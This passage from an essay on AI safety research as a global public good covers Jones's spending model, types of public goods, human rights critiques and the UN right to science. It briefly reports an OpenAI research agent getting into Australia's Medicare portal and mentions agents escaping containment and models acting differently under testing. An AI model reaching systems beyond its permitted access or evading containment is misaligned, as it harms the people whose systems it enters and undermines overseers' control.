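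The researchers had expected players to be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no significant difference. The players' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had made one in the previous round. Those who fell behind also tended to take more risks, though this pattern was weaker. The team looked for both patterns only after its original hypotheses had failed. Because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, the experiment is evidence about rivalry, not about a shared danger.

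### How much spending would be worthwhile

The best-known estimate of what the United States should spend comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). Jones began with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease that killed around 0.3 percent of those it threatened. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

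The model behind the estimate has one typical American who can consume income or spend it on reducing a single risk of extinction. The risk arrives after ten years. It is 1 percent if nobody spends anything, and unlimited spending could remove half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The typical American puts no value on future generations. Jones gives a shortcut for the share of GDP to spend each year:

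share ≈ (φ × δ × V) − 1/(ξ × T)

Here δ is the risk, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, and V is the value of remaining life, in years of consumption. T is the number of years available, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove. With δ at 1 percent, φ at one half and V at about 120, the first term is 0.6. With ξ at one half and T at ten, the second is 0.2. The difference is 40 percent of GDP, which is too large for the shortcut to be accurate. The exact solution is 15.8 percent.

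| Change to the assumptions | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, including risks from zero to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. But in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. For example, if the risk is 0.1 percent and everything else is unchanged, optimal spending is zero.

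The result therefore depends mostly on the size of the risk and how much spending can reduce it, and nobody knows either well. It also depends on the value of a life, but economists have decades of evidence on that. Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending against catastrophes, without relying on benefits to people in the distant future.

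Much of the 15.8 percent might be income that people gave up by developing AI more slowly, just as most of the pandemic's cost was lost activity, so it would be a mistake to read the figure as a research budget. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who discussed the paper at a conference, pointed out that all American investment in AI was about 1 percent of GDP at the time. He also asked whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of development, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both.

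Jones also counts only American lives. In terms of the three blocs, the model shows how much A would spend if it cared only about itself, not the joint optimum. If the estimate is anywhere near right, free-riding can't be the main reason the United States spends so little, because the country is underspending even for its own sake.

Spending on asteroid detection and deflection suggests that this is possible. *Existential AI risk* (2025), Judith Chevalier's reply to Jones, uses American spending as a test case. It came to less than $2 billion between 2015 and 2024. Chevalier generously assumed a cost of $3 billion and guessed that the work had halved the risk. On those figures, the United States paid about $0.75 million for each American life it could expect to save over ten years, a tenth of the value that Jones's method implies. European governments spent about half as much per person,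 and other countries spent hardly anything.

Chevalier suggests that the public finds small probabilities hard to judge, and that people may not regard extinction as equal to the sum of everyone's deaths. Free-riding may also matter, because a nation can keep a vaccine to itself but not the benefits of asteroid defence or AI safety. The protection is worth just as much to Americans when other countries share it, but they have a reason to hope that someone else will pay. AI adds a difficulty that asteroids don't, because developing it is profitable. If rich countries slowed their own development, others might speed up to take the profits.

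### Where the next dollar should go

Jones's model adds up all spending as if a dollar did equal good wherever it went, which is badly wrong for some kinds of safety work. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists had usually assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. A good supplied this way is now called a total-effort good. Only the largest contribution counts for a best-shot good, and only the smallest for a weakest-link good. Scott Barrett later classified global public goods this way in *Why Cooperate?*, and Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, applied Barrett's categories to AI.

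Suppose three developers have reached safety levels of 90, 60 and 20, and a dollar buys the same small improvement at any of them.

| Type of good | Overall level | Where the next dollar should go | Safety work that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort (the sum) | 170 | Anywhere, or the cheapest place if costs differ | Searching for flaws, testing in many languages, collecting incident reports |
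| Best shot (the highest) | 90 | The developer at 90 | Discovering a new training or interpretability method |
| Weakest link (the lowest) | 20 | The developer at 20 | Protecting dangerous models from theft, running safeguards on every dangerous system |

If the good is weakest-link, raising the lowest-scoring developer from 20 to 60 triples everyone's safety, while raising the leader by 40 points achieves nothing. If the good is best-shot, raising the lowest-scoring developer by 40 points achieves nothing, because a method worse than the best published one adds little. Real cases are usually less extreme. A second laboratory that repeats an experiment may catch a mistake, and one badly guarded model doesn't cancel out all the protection elsewhere.

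The types also differ in who will pay. A best-shot good needs only one willing provider, so it suits a privileged group. Wulfsohn put the technical problems of AI safety in this category, along with asteroid defence, and expected governments to make a serious attempt at them as long as they weren't racing each other. Chevalier's findings about asteroids suggest the attempt may be less serious than Wulfsohn expected. With a weakest-link good, nobody gains by providing more than the lowest contributor, but a rich actor can gain a lot by paying to raise that contributor's level.

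Laboratory experiments give this theory some support. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), players who contributed one after another, and could see what others had done, behaved much as the theory predicts for all three types. When they contributed at the same time, without knowing each other's choices, they made only partial progress towards the best outcome. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) finds that suitable institutions generally lead to more cooperation in milder versions of these goods, where the smallest or largest contribution matters most but isn't the only one that counts.

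Barrett's two other categories concern behaviour more than money. Mutual restraint means that countries refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Slowing an AI race would also belong here. Restraint needs no shared fund, but it is hard to enforce. Coordination means that everyone adopts the same standard, such as a common definition of an AI incident. This is easy to enforce, because once enough others adopt the standard, each country has its own reasons to follow.

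Efficiency alone can justify including poorer countries, but only in some of these cases. If a laboratory in a poorer country runs a dangerous model on badly protected computers, rich countries gain by paying to protect it, whatever they think about fairness. The same logic applies to disease eradication and securing nuclear materials, which Barrett gives as examples of weakest-link goods. But most countries currently have no such model, because so few of the largest computing clusters are outside the United States and China, so the argument doesn't apply to them. It applies to more countries when a developer publishes a powerful model's weights, because then anyone with enough chips to run the model can be the weakest link.

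For total-effort work, the most efficient choice is to fund whoever adds the most per dollar. Testers in Nairobi might find failures in Swahili that testers in California would miss, and do so for less money. If they had no such advantage, hiring them would not be justified on efficiency grounds.

On efficiency grounds, poorer countries have the weakest claim to funding for best-shot research. If one laboratory in California is the most likely to discover a method for keeping AI agents under control, the efficient choice is to fund that laboratory, and a university in Lima has no claim to a share. People in Lima still benefit if the laboratory releases the method, and releasing it is generally efficient because another user costs almost nothing. Protection may then depend on the last developer to adopt the method, so the same programme could need money in California first and in poorer countries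 later. But even when it is efficient to pay for those countries' defences, efficiency justifies giving them a say in what the laboratory studies only where they know something that the laboratory doesn't.

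## Human rights objections to the public goods account

A person in Lima has a lot at stake in how a laboratory in California studies AI agents, but on efficiency grounds they should have a say only if they know something the laboratory doesn't. Some human rights scholars see this as a fault in the public goods account itself, while other critics mainly object to how diplomats and companies use it. Better drafting can correct misuse of the phrase, but people who rely on a faulty theory will reach bad conclusions even if they apply it carefully.

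### Willingness to pay

The efficiency rule adds up what each person would pay for one more unit of a good. The objection to it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What people would pay for safety depends on how much money they have, as well as on how much they want to be safe.
2. The rule therefore counts a poor person's safety for less than a rich person's.
3. Human rights belong to everyone equally, whatever their income.
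4. So a government that respects human rights can't let the rule alone decide whose safety to buy.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two research programmes cost $100 million each, and each cuts the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for a million people, saving about 100 lives. One protects people who earn $80,000 a year and would each pay $1,000 for that reduction in risk. The other protects people who earn $2,000 a year and would each pay $25, the same share of their income. The benefits are valued at $1 billion for the richer group and $25 million for the poorer one, so only the richer group's programme is valued at more than it costs, although both save the same number of lives.

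Economists can answer with distributional weights, which multiply each person's benefit by a number that rises as income falls. A common formula is

weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^η

where η (eta) sets how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. If the reference income is $80,000 and η is 1, each dollar of benefit to the poorer group counts 40 times, and the two programmes come out equal at $1 billion. Even with η at one half, the poorer group's benefits come to about $158 million, which is more than the cost. But this works only if richer people pay. If the poorer group had to find the $100 million itself, its costs would need the same weight as its benefits, and the programme would fail again.

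The other answer is to give the poorer group money instead. Their programme costs $100 a head and they value it at $25, so most of them would rather have the $100. A government that gives them research instead overrides their judgment about what they need. This is a good argument when someone actually hands over the cash, but usually nobody does, and the choice is between research that protects the poorer group and research that doesn't. According to *Public Goods and the Distribution of Income*, the right way to work out who gains from a public good also depends on the purpose of the calculation, such as deciding how much of the good to provide or how much income to redistribute.

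Transfers also matter for where the work is done. Suppose a round of tests for dangerous behaviour costs $6 million in Kenya and $10 million in the United States, and is worth $4 million to Kenyans and $20 million to Americans. It is efficient to run the tests in Kenya, but if Kenya pays for them, it ends up $2 million worse off than with no tests, while Americans gain $20 million. The Norwegian economist Agnar Sandmo reached the same conclusion with a model of one rich and one poor country. Kaul, Conceição and colleagues (2003) summarise his model in *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods* and write that it is hard to provide a global public good both efficiently and fairly without transfers between countries.

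This objection weakens the usual way of measuring benefits, by willingness to pay, but it doesn't affect the definition of a public good, because neither rivalry nor excludability depends on anyone's income. The objection is also stronger for some safety research than for other research. A lower risk of catastrophe protects poor people whatever they would pay for it. Willingness to pay has more influence on which dangers researchers study, and a failure that appears only in the languages of poor countries could remain a low priority for a long time.

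### Saksena's case against the phrase

During the covid-19 pandemic, more than 100 states sponsored a proposal at the World Health Assembly to call the vaccine a global public good. The assembly rejected it and applied the phrase to "extensive immunization" instead. Writing as regulators were approving the first vaccines, Nivedita Saksena thought the original wording wouldn't have helped poorer countries much either.

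One of Saksena's objections is that the phrase "global public good" is ill-defined. It has no formal legal definition, and people have used it for health in general, disease surveillance and the cost-effectiveness of drugs. In practice, this leaves funders to choose which of these goods to fund. Gavi, the partnership that buys vaccines for poorer countries, gets most of its money from rich-country governments and the Gates Foundation, and spends most of it in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia.

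The reply is that the economists' definition is quite precise, and the vagueness comes from people who stretch it. AI safety has the same problem, as the seven candidates that Blomquist's team collected show. Donors would have this power whatever the research was called. A fund for "the human right to safe AI" would follow its donors' priorities too, unless its rules gave other people votes. So both complaints are about how the term is used, though the one about donors is still a serious warning for anyone designing a fund.

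Saksena also argues that the framework gives duties only to states. Governments must fund and deliver the good, but the framework does not address the companies that hold the patents and know-how, or the World Trade Organization, whose rules protect those patents. This gap could be wider in frontier AI, because a handful of companies have the models, the chips and many of the methods.

But the theory doesn't require this either. Economists who find that a company is endangering bystanders regularly recommend taxing it or making it liable. Rights scholars have had to deal with a similar habit of looking only to the state. In *What could a human right to participate in science be?*, the Oxford philosopher Jonathan Wolff (2026) argues that matching a right with a single duty and then looking for whoever holds it is too crude. He starts with health during the pandemic, when individuals had a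 duty not to infect others, employers had to protect their staff, and only governments could reliably provide healthcare. He expects a right to take part in science to similarly create duties for individuals, universities, learned societies and states. A frontier developer would fit easily into that list, although Wolff doesn't discuss AI.

The last complaint is about inequality between countries, and it is harder to answer. Effective HIV treatment existed by 1994, but drug companies said for years that they couldn't charge less than $15,000 a year for it. Cheaper generic versions became widely available only from 2001, and millions of people in poorer countries died in the meantime. Saksena argues that a framework based only on asking governments to supply a good can't deal with the scarcity that patents create, or with the history that left some countries able to pay and others not.

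Economic theory mostly supports Saksena on patents, since it is wasteful to keep people from using a non-rival good. Economists usually defend patents because they encourage the next invention, which is a reason to limit them rather than to keep them at full strength in an emergency. The public goods theory does not account for history. Its model treats two countries with the same income and the same exposure to AI identically, even if one of them is poor because of what the other did to it.

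### A looser definition

James Love, director of Knowledge Ecology International, which works on access to knowledge, drew almost the opposite lesson from the same dispute. The United States had objected to "public good" in the draft resolution because the term was not well defined, and proposed "global benefit" instead. In an article for Developing Economics (2020), Love defended calling vaccines and drugs public goods and criticized the strict definition as an obstacle.

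Love's best evidence comes from Samuelson, who proposed this definition. Samuelson presented the pure public good as "an extreme polar case", to contrast with the equally extreme case of a perfectly working market. His examples were national defence and an outdoor circus. He later regretted the word "the" in the title "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure", and he listed other reasons for governments to spend money, including redistribution, weak competition, and private gain that conflicts with the interests of society. In 1958 he added that a good that isn't purely public need not be purely private, giving the example of information that costs nothing to pass on.

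Love would therefore use "public good" roughly as most people do, for things that governments try to make widely available, with universal access at least as a goal. Vaccine know-how is the clearest case. It is non-rival, and others can exclude people from it mainly because they choose to keep it secret or restrict it through intellectual property law. Love thought hoarding scarce doses was deplorable but predictable, and hoarding the know-how was indefensible.

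The argument also applies well to safety methods, which are non-rival and become excludable when someone decides to restrict them. A government doesn't need to prove that a monitoring technique is a pure public good before paying for it or requiring its release. Under Love's definition, however, the term no longer explains anything. If a public good is whatever governments ought to make available, calling safety research one doesn't help a finance ministry understand why companies underfund it, or whether it will be harder to produce or to distribute. It seems better to keep the strict definition for diagnosing these problems and to argue openly that people are owed access.

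### Kaul's three tests

Inge Kaul, who led the UN Development Programme's work on global public goods, tried to keep both the diagnosis and the concern for access. She and her colleagues distinguish goods that could be public, because they are non-rival, non-excludable or both, from goods that are public in fact, because everyone can use them. Technology and policy can move a good from one group to the other. For example, basic education is rival and excludable, but many states make it free and compulsory.

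They assess how public a good is in three respects: who can use it, who takes part in decisions about it, and how evenly its net benefits are spread. They draw these as a triangle, so a lopsided shape shows where the good is less public. Global public goods typically score high on use and low on decisions, since a few governments make choices that affect everybody. A rough application to safety research might look like this.

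| | Use | Decisions | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of catastrophe | Everyone, with no way to opt out | A few developers and states set the level of risk | Wide, but developers also keep the profits from the systems that create the risk |
| A monitoring method that a developer publishes | Anyone with the engineers and chips to run it | The developer chose the problem | Mostly laboratories and their customers |
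| Joint tests by national AI safety institutes | Anyone, if the institutes release the software | Member governments | Mostly members, unless the tests cover other countries' languages and risks |

This is probably the best reply to the charge that public goods theory ignores power. It lets an economist say that a good reaches everyone and is still badly governed. Kaul and colleagues also include fairness in their definitions of "global". The stricter definition requires benefits for all countries, people and generations. The looser one requires benefits for more than one group of countries, without discrimination against any population group or generation. A safeguard that worked well in English and badly in Swahili would fail even the looser definition.

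A human rights lawyer could still raise two objections. First, Kaul and colleagues say that publicness in decisions and in net benefits is not part of the definition of a public good, so a government can accept the whole definition without making either of them public. Second, a low score on the triangle shows policymakers that an institution needs review, but it doesn't mean that anyone in particular has been wronged. It gives a Kenyan nurse or a Peruvian engineer nothing to claim and no body to claim it from.

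### Besson's alternative

Samantha Besson, an international lawyer at the Collège de France in Paris, rejects the economists' notion for science altogether, for four reasons.

She first objects that the public goods account defines the good by contrast with private interests. Economists start with separate people who have their own preferences, and call a good public when trade among those people would supply too little of it. If the value of science doesn't come from adding up separate interests, this definition starts from the wrong premise. An economist can reply that the people in the model can care about anything, including strangers and the truth. Interests also clash in frontier AI, where a developer can profit from speed that puts everyone else at risk, so a definition built around that clash may suit safety research better than astronomy.

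Besson objects that the notion of a commodity turns science into something that one party supplies and others consume. People who only receive results are not taking part in science, so if taking part matters, the public goods account misses some of what science is worth. The objection is correct but limited, because much safety research does resemble a product. A hospital that needs to repair its software wants an accurate and timely list of flaws, and few of its staff will mind that they didn't help compile it.

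Besson's deeper objection is to treating law as a mere instrument. In the economists' account, a law is a tool for getting the right quantity of a good, like a tax or a subsidy, and a government should drop it when a cheaper tool appears. Human rights law also settles who may make a claim and what nobody may do to them, even when ignoring the claim would be cheaper. For example, even if testing a medical AI system on patients without telling them were the quickest way to find its failures, the number of lives saved wouldn't settle whether the test was acceptable. An economist can treat the right as a constraint and look for the best programme among those that violate nobody's rights. This reply works, but the constraint has to come from outside the economic theory, which is more or less Besson's point.

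Finally, Besson argues that the economists look at outcomes instead of the practice of science. Two worlds could have an equally low risk of catastrophe, even if in one a single company discovered everything in secret and in the other researchers in 50 countries worked it out through public debate. The efficiency rule ranks these worlds equally if they cost the same, and Besson would say that it ignores a difference that matters. Economists could add a value for taking part, but if they measured it by what people would pay, they would bring back the bias towards the rich. Their better reply is that when the survival of billions of people is at stake, the outcome can reasonably outweigh even serious concerns about how science is done.

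Besson prefers to describe science as a participatory good, an idea she takes from the legal philosopher Denise Réaume. In a 1988 article, Réaume distinguished goods that just happen to be shared from goods whose value lies partly in people producing and enjoying them together. One contractor can put up a street lamp, and a person walking home alone gets the full benefit. But nobody can play a team game alone, and playing together is most of the point. If science is more like the game, shutting people out takes away part of the good, even if they get all the results.

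Much of the safety research inside companies does not fit this description well. Hundreds of people may work together on a monitoring system, and many of them no doubt enjoy it, but its value lies mainly in catching dangerous behaviour. It would protect someone in Lima just as well if one engineer had built it alone. To the extent that the work is a participatory good, it is one for employees, and the employer decides who can take part.

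Besson could answer that secret company research is a poor example of science, not a counterexample to her account, because science is still a collective activity even when it is badly run and excludes people who should take part. That answer would be fair if all safety research were science in the full sense, but some of it is closer to security work or product engineering, which few people think the public has a right to join.

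The account fits other parts of the field much better. One laboratory could not decide for everyone else how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, or what counts as harm from a chatbot, because such a decision is good partly when the people who have to live with it helped to make it. Criticism of published results similarly depends on outsiders who are free to disagree.

Wolff gives a more practical argument for participation. People who have the talent and the wish to do science, but can't get in, lose a way to flourish, a way to contribute to other people's lives, and the chance to amaze others with what they find. Philosophers discuss the chance to contribute as "contributive justice", mostly in connection with unemployment. Wolff also explains how exclusion happens without anybody breaking discrimination law. A novelist can prove their ability by writing a first book alone before facing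 a publisher, but a scientist has to convince many people before getting the chance to lead serious work, so prejudice has more opportunities to do damage. Frontier AI safety is an extreme case, because an outsider usually needs access to a developer's model before they can show that they deserve it.

Wolff doesn't think everybody should take part in science on equal terms, because science would lose its rigour. Yet he can't find a general rule that would keep out junk research and admit, say, experienced indigenous hunters who understand their local environment better than visiting experts. He leaves each branch of science to set its own standards and watch for prejudice in applying them. That is a weak safeguard in AI safety, where the people who set the standards often work for the companies under study.

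It is also unclear who would hold a right to a participatory good. Réaume thought that only a group could, because no individual can enjoy such a good alone, but human rights mostly belong to individuals. A right to take part avoids most of this difficulty, since a person can object to being shut out of a game without claiming that others must keep playing it. Such a right would give an engineer in Lima grounds to complain about unfair exclusion from a research programme, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to start the programme. The economists' argument about underfunding is still a better case for starting one.

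### When everyone is responsible

The phrase "global public good" could also help the companies it is supposed to put under pressure, because of the accountability problem that Blomquist and colleagues raised. When everyone has a duty to provide safety, it is harder to blame anyone in particular for failing to do so, including the developers who create most of the danger.

Some evidence suggests that companies already talk this way. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 safety documents from three companies that make AI chatbots. They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language supports the power of the people who use it. The documents spread responsibility widely across companies, users and governments but left it unclear who was accountable to whom. They presented governance largely as internal committees and selective calls for regulation. According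 to De and colleagues, the companies also promoted a "perceived participatory agenda", which gives the impression of public involvement while limiting outside oversight.

This is a close reading of what three companies chose to publish, so it can't show how they behave, and it doesn't show that the language of public goods caused any of it. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, describes a similar move by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. When he announced looser restrictions on ChatGPT, he presented the old ones as a burden on the many users who had no mental health problems. The commentary argues that this shifts blame from the company that introduced the risk to its users. That may be a little harsh, since restrictions can burden people who don't need them, but a company that removes them is still responsible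 for what follows.

One reply is that a shared benefit doesn't imply a shared duty. Everyone in a town benefits from clean air, but the owner of a polluting factory still has to fit the filter. Economists call the factory's pollution a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, and they often recommend that whoever causes such a cost should pay for it.

Even so, the efficiency rule treats the factory and a benefactor alike. In the earlier example of three blocs, B and C could gain by paying A to do more safety research than it would do alone. This is a sensible bargain if the danger is natural, such as an asteroid, but if it comes from A's own developers, B and C are paying A to stop endangering them. The amount of research and the total gain are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires an account of who owes what to whom. Calling safety a "good"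 makes it easy to overlook that question.

A government can reduce this risk by separating spending on shared research from spending to contain a particular company's agent. Many countries can reasonably join in funding research into problems that any developer might face, such as how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. But a company should pay to contain its own agent, and donating to the common fund shouldn't reduce its liability if the agent escapes.

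## What the human right to science requires, and of whom

In international human rights law, the right to science begins with Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. The article gives everyone a right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits". The Declaration isn't a treaty, but in 1966 governments turned much of it into binding law, partly through the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, whose Article 15 covers science.

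### From sharing in science to enjoying its benefits

Article 15 gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. States must also take steps to conserve, develop and spread science, and they must respect the freedom that research needs. The wording on international cooperation is softer, since states only recognise that it is beneficial.

The right to "share in" science became a right to "enjoy the benefits" of it. Besson's *International cooperation under the human right to science* links the change to the Cold War and argues that it gave scientists freedom of research and everyone else a passive right to the results. People who needed medicines or food then relied on the rights to health and food, and the right to science fell out of use until UN bodies began to revive it about 15 years ago.

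The fullest product of that revival is *General comment No. 25* (2020), from the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the 18 independent experts who monitor how states carry out the Covenant. A general comment sets out the Committee's reading of the Covenant. In this one, the Committee restored participation to the right, writing that everyone has a right to take part in scientific progress and in decisions about its direction.

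They gave two main arguments for this. One is historical. The drafters of Article 15 meant to develop Article 27, and the French, Spanish and Russian versions of the Declaration speak of participating in scientific advancement where the English has "share". The other is that Article 15 separately protects the right to take part in cultural life, and science is part of culture. The second argument seems stronger. Besson wants the same result as the Committee, but she thinks the states that wrote the Covenant abandoned participation. If she is right, the drafting history is weak evidence for that result.

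Secrecy gives a developer only weak grounds to argue that its internal safety work isn't science and so falls outside Article 15. The Committee took its definition of science from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Under that definition, scientists validate their findings by sharing them and through peer review, and a monitoring tool that never leaves the company has gone through neither. But the Committee also treated research inside companies as scientific research and counted technology among the applications of science.

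### What states have to do

The Committee divided the right into five elements. One is freedom of research, and the table shows how the other four could apply to AI safety.

| Element | What the Committee asks of states | A possible application to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Make sure that science takes place, and open the results of publicly funded research to the public | A monitoring method that a state paid for goes online |
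| Accessibility | Give everyone equal access to applications, to information about risks and to the chance to take part | A Kenyan nurse can find out which dangers testers found in a medical chatbot |
| Quality | Rely on up-to-date science that others can verify, and regulate or certify products where necessary | Outside researchers can repeat a safety test before a regulator relies on it |
| Acceptability | Apply ethical standards, and adapt science to different cultures and needs | Safeguards work in Swahili and for blind users, and people consent before researchers experiment on them |

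Freedom of research includes, in principle, a scientist's right to publish. Any contract that restricts publication should be reasonable, proportionate and consistent with the public interest. A researcher whose employer forbids any mention of a dangerous flaw in its model would have a good argument that the contract fails this standard, at least when the flaw no longer helps attackers.

States can carry out many of these duties gradually, but they must start within a reasonably short time and use the maximum of their available resources, which is less in Malawi than in Germany. The duty not to discriminate applies at once. A poor state needn't build a computing cluster this year, but if it has one, it can't exclude women or an ethnic minority while it waits for more money. The Committee also strongly presumed that backward steps are not allowed, and its examples include changes in law or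 policy that reduce international collaboration on science.

Some duties, called core obligations, take priority, and a state that fails to meet them must show that it made every reasonable effort to do so. They include removing unjustified limits on access to scientific knowledge, adopting a national law on the right with remedies for violations, and fostering international contacts. States must also give priority in public spending to research where the need for progress in health, food and other basic needs is greatest, and this core obligation may count against frontier AI safety research. A government with a small research budget and a serious malaria problem could reasonably conclude that Article 15 requires it to put malaria research ahead of AI safety research.

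The Committee's precautionary principle strengthens the case for safety research. When an action may cause unacceptable harm, states should act to avoid or reduce it even if the science is uncertain. Unacceptable harm includes threats to human life, serious and effectively irreversible damage, and harm imposed without adequate regard for the rights of those it affects. Losing control of a powerful AI system could meet all three descriptions. In controversial cases, the Committee wanted the risks made public so that society could decide whether to accept them, which gives people a claim to be told about dangers as well as protected from them.

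Precaution applies more readily to the use of a technology than to research on it, because a state that restricts research has to meet a stricter test. This distinction works fairly well for a drug, which stays in the laboratory until a company sells it, but less well for AI agents. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal was running in the company's internal research, so a regulator who had waited for the product would have been too late. A state could argue that an experiment is already a use once it can reach other people's computers. That seems right, but the Committee didn't write the rule with such experiments in mind.

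The Committee considers private research compatible with the Covenant but thinks it needs correcting. Companies may fund only what is profitable, as drug companies did when they neglected the diseases of the poor. Intellectual property can also delay the sharing of results and make them unaffordable for some people. The Committee's remedies include public funding for neglected work and rewards that don't depend on sales. An economist worried about underprovision would recommend similar remedies, but the Committee based its priorities on people's needs and rights, not their willingness to pay. It also asked for disclosure of conflicts of interest, citing tobacco companies that funded research related to their own business. AI developers are in a similar position when they fund studies of their own models' safety.

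Finally, the Committee asked states to cooperate internationally. Richer states should help fund scientific education, research and training in developing countries, and their scientists should work with scientists there. States should share the benefits of science, particularly with poorer communities. They should also make agreements against dangers that cross borders, and the Committee named AI-based autonomous weapons as one of these. It gave no figure for how much any one state must contribute.

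### A case: tests for biological weapons knowledge

Suppose a state that has ratified the Covenant pays a public institute to test whether AI models can help someone make a biological weapon. The institute publishes its method but keeps the test questions secret. It lets outside researchers work on the tests only if they are citizens of allied countries.

Publishing the method is what the Committee asks for with publicly funded research. The other two decisions limit people's rights, so they have to pass the test in Article 4 of the Covenant. As the Committee reads it, a limitation has to satisfy these conditions:

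1. The law provides for it.
2. It promotes "the general welfare in a democratic society".
3. It is compatible with the nature of the right, including the core obligations.
4. No less restrictive measure could reasonably achieve the same aim.
5. The burden on the right doesn't outweigh the benefit.

Keeping the questions secret should meet the conditions if the institute handles it carefully. A statute or regulation would have to say what the institute may withhold and on what grounds, because a director's unwritten practice isn't law. The aims are legitimate, since some questions could help an attacker and all of them lose value if developers train on them. A blanket rule would have trouble meeting the fourth condition, because keeping every question secret permanently goes further than either aim needs. The institute could instead release harmless questions once it stops using them, publish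 a few samples, and let independent reviewers inspect the rest.

The nationality rule is harder to defend. Suppose 400 researchers apply to the institute, 100 from allied countries and 300 from elsewhere. One applicant from an allied country and three of the others would pass what they learned to a weapons programme. The institute can refuse everyone from non-allied countries, or it can check each applicant's employers, funding and past work. In this example, the checks would catch three of the four and wrongly reject 5 percent of the harmless applicants.

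| Rule | Dangerous applicants stopped | Harmless applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality bar | 3 of 4 | 297 of 396 |
| Individual vetting | 3 of 4 | About 20 of 396 |
| Individual vetting with poor foreign records | 1 of 4 | About 20 of 396 |

With good records, vetting gives the same protection as the bar and refuses about 277 fewer harmless people, so the bar fails the fourth condition. The last row gives the state its best defence of the bar. Allied governments may confirm an applicant's history and prosecute a leak, while a hostile government may do neither, so vetting could be much weaker for the people the state worries about most. In that case, the bar might meet the fourth condition if vetting were the only alternative. But the state would still have to consider other measures, such as supervised work on its own premises, or a system that scores outsiders' models without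 showing them the questions. It could also limit the bar to the most hazardous questions.

The fifth condition is the least predictable. A government could argue that one leak might kill thousands of people, and that this risk justifies even 297 unfair refusals. Lawyers have no formula for weighing one against the other, but they can ask for evidence that the bar lowers the risk. In the example, the bar would not have stopped the allied applicant.

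The Committee also lists prohibited grounds of discrimination, which include national origin but not citizenship. The International Court of Justice held in 2021, in a dispute between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, that "national origin" in the treaty against racial discrimination doesn't cover a person's current nationality. The institute could cite that ruling. However, the Committee's list ends with "any other relevant status", and the Committee had already written in its general comment No. 20 (2009) that nationality shouldn't bar access to Covenant rights. It allows differences in treatment that have a reasonable and objective justification, so roughly the same questions about aims and alternatives apply.

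If the institute also refused a French citizen because she was born in Iran, it would be using a listed ground directly and could no longer rely on the defence based on citizenship. An institute that had admitted researchers from everywhere and then stopped doing so would also face the presumption against backward steps.

### What binds states and what doesn't

The Covenant binds the states that ratified it, but *General comment No. 25*, the Committee's interpretation of it, is not binding and depends on persuasion. Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann write in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that the comment's impact depends on how legitimate states and others find it. A government would find it hard to dismiss the parts that are close to the treaty's words, including the freedom of research, the ban on discrimination and the conditions for limiting rights. It could contest the right to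 take part in decisions about the direction of science without looking unreasonable, because that right is further from the text.

More than 170 states are parties to the Covenant, including China, which ratified it in 2001. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it, so its only obligation is not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Article 15 therefore binds only one of the two leading countries in frontier AI. The Universal Declaration doesn't bind the United States to a right to science either. Lawyers regard some of its rights, such as freedom from torture, as customary law that binds every state, but a customary rule needs consistent state practice, and there is very little of that on science.

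Treatment Action Group (2020), an American health advocacy organisation, wrote that governments, scholars and activists had rarely acted on the right to science. In the same year, the Committee complained that science was among the areas states gave least attention in their reports to it.

When the Committee closed its session in February 2026, 21 parties had never submitted their first report, and 15 of those were more than ten years late, according to the United Nations' *Closing of session* (2026). Individuals can complain to the Committee only about the roughly 30 states that have accepted a separate protocol, which neither the United States nor China has done. The 42 complaints the Committee dealt with at its February session were all about housing, and all were against Spain or Italy.

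This record makes it unlikely that anyone will soon win a case about AI safety research under Article 15, but the right can still be useful. A court or parliament can apply the limitation test without waiting for a complaint to reach the UN committee in Geneva, and a research ministry can write the test into a grant agreement.

### What companies owe

A frontier developer isn't a party to the Covenant and can't violate it directly, so the Committee calls on states to regulate. They should stop companies from discriminating or blocking access to knowledge, and legally require human rights due diligence, especially from big technology companies. Due diligence means that a company identifies how its activities could harm people's rights, prevents or reduces that harm, and accounts for what it did.

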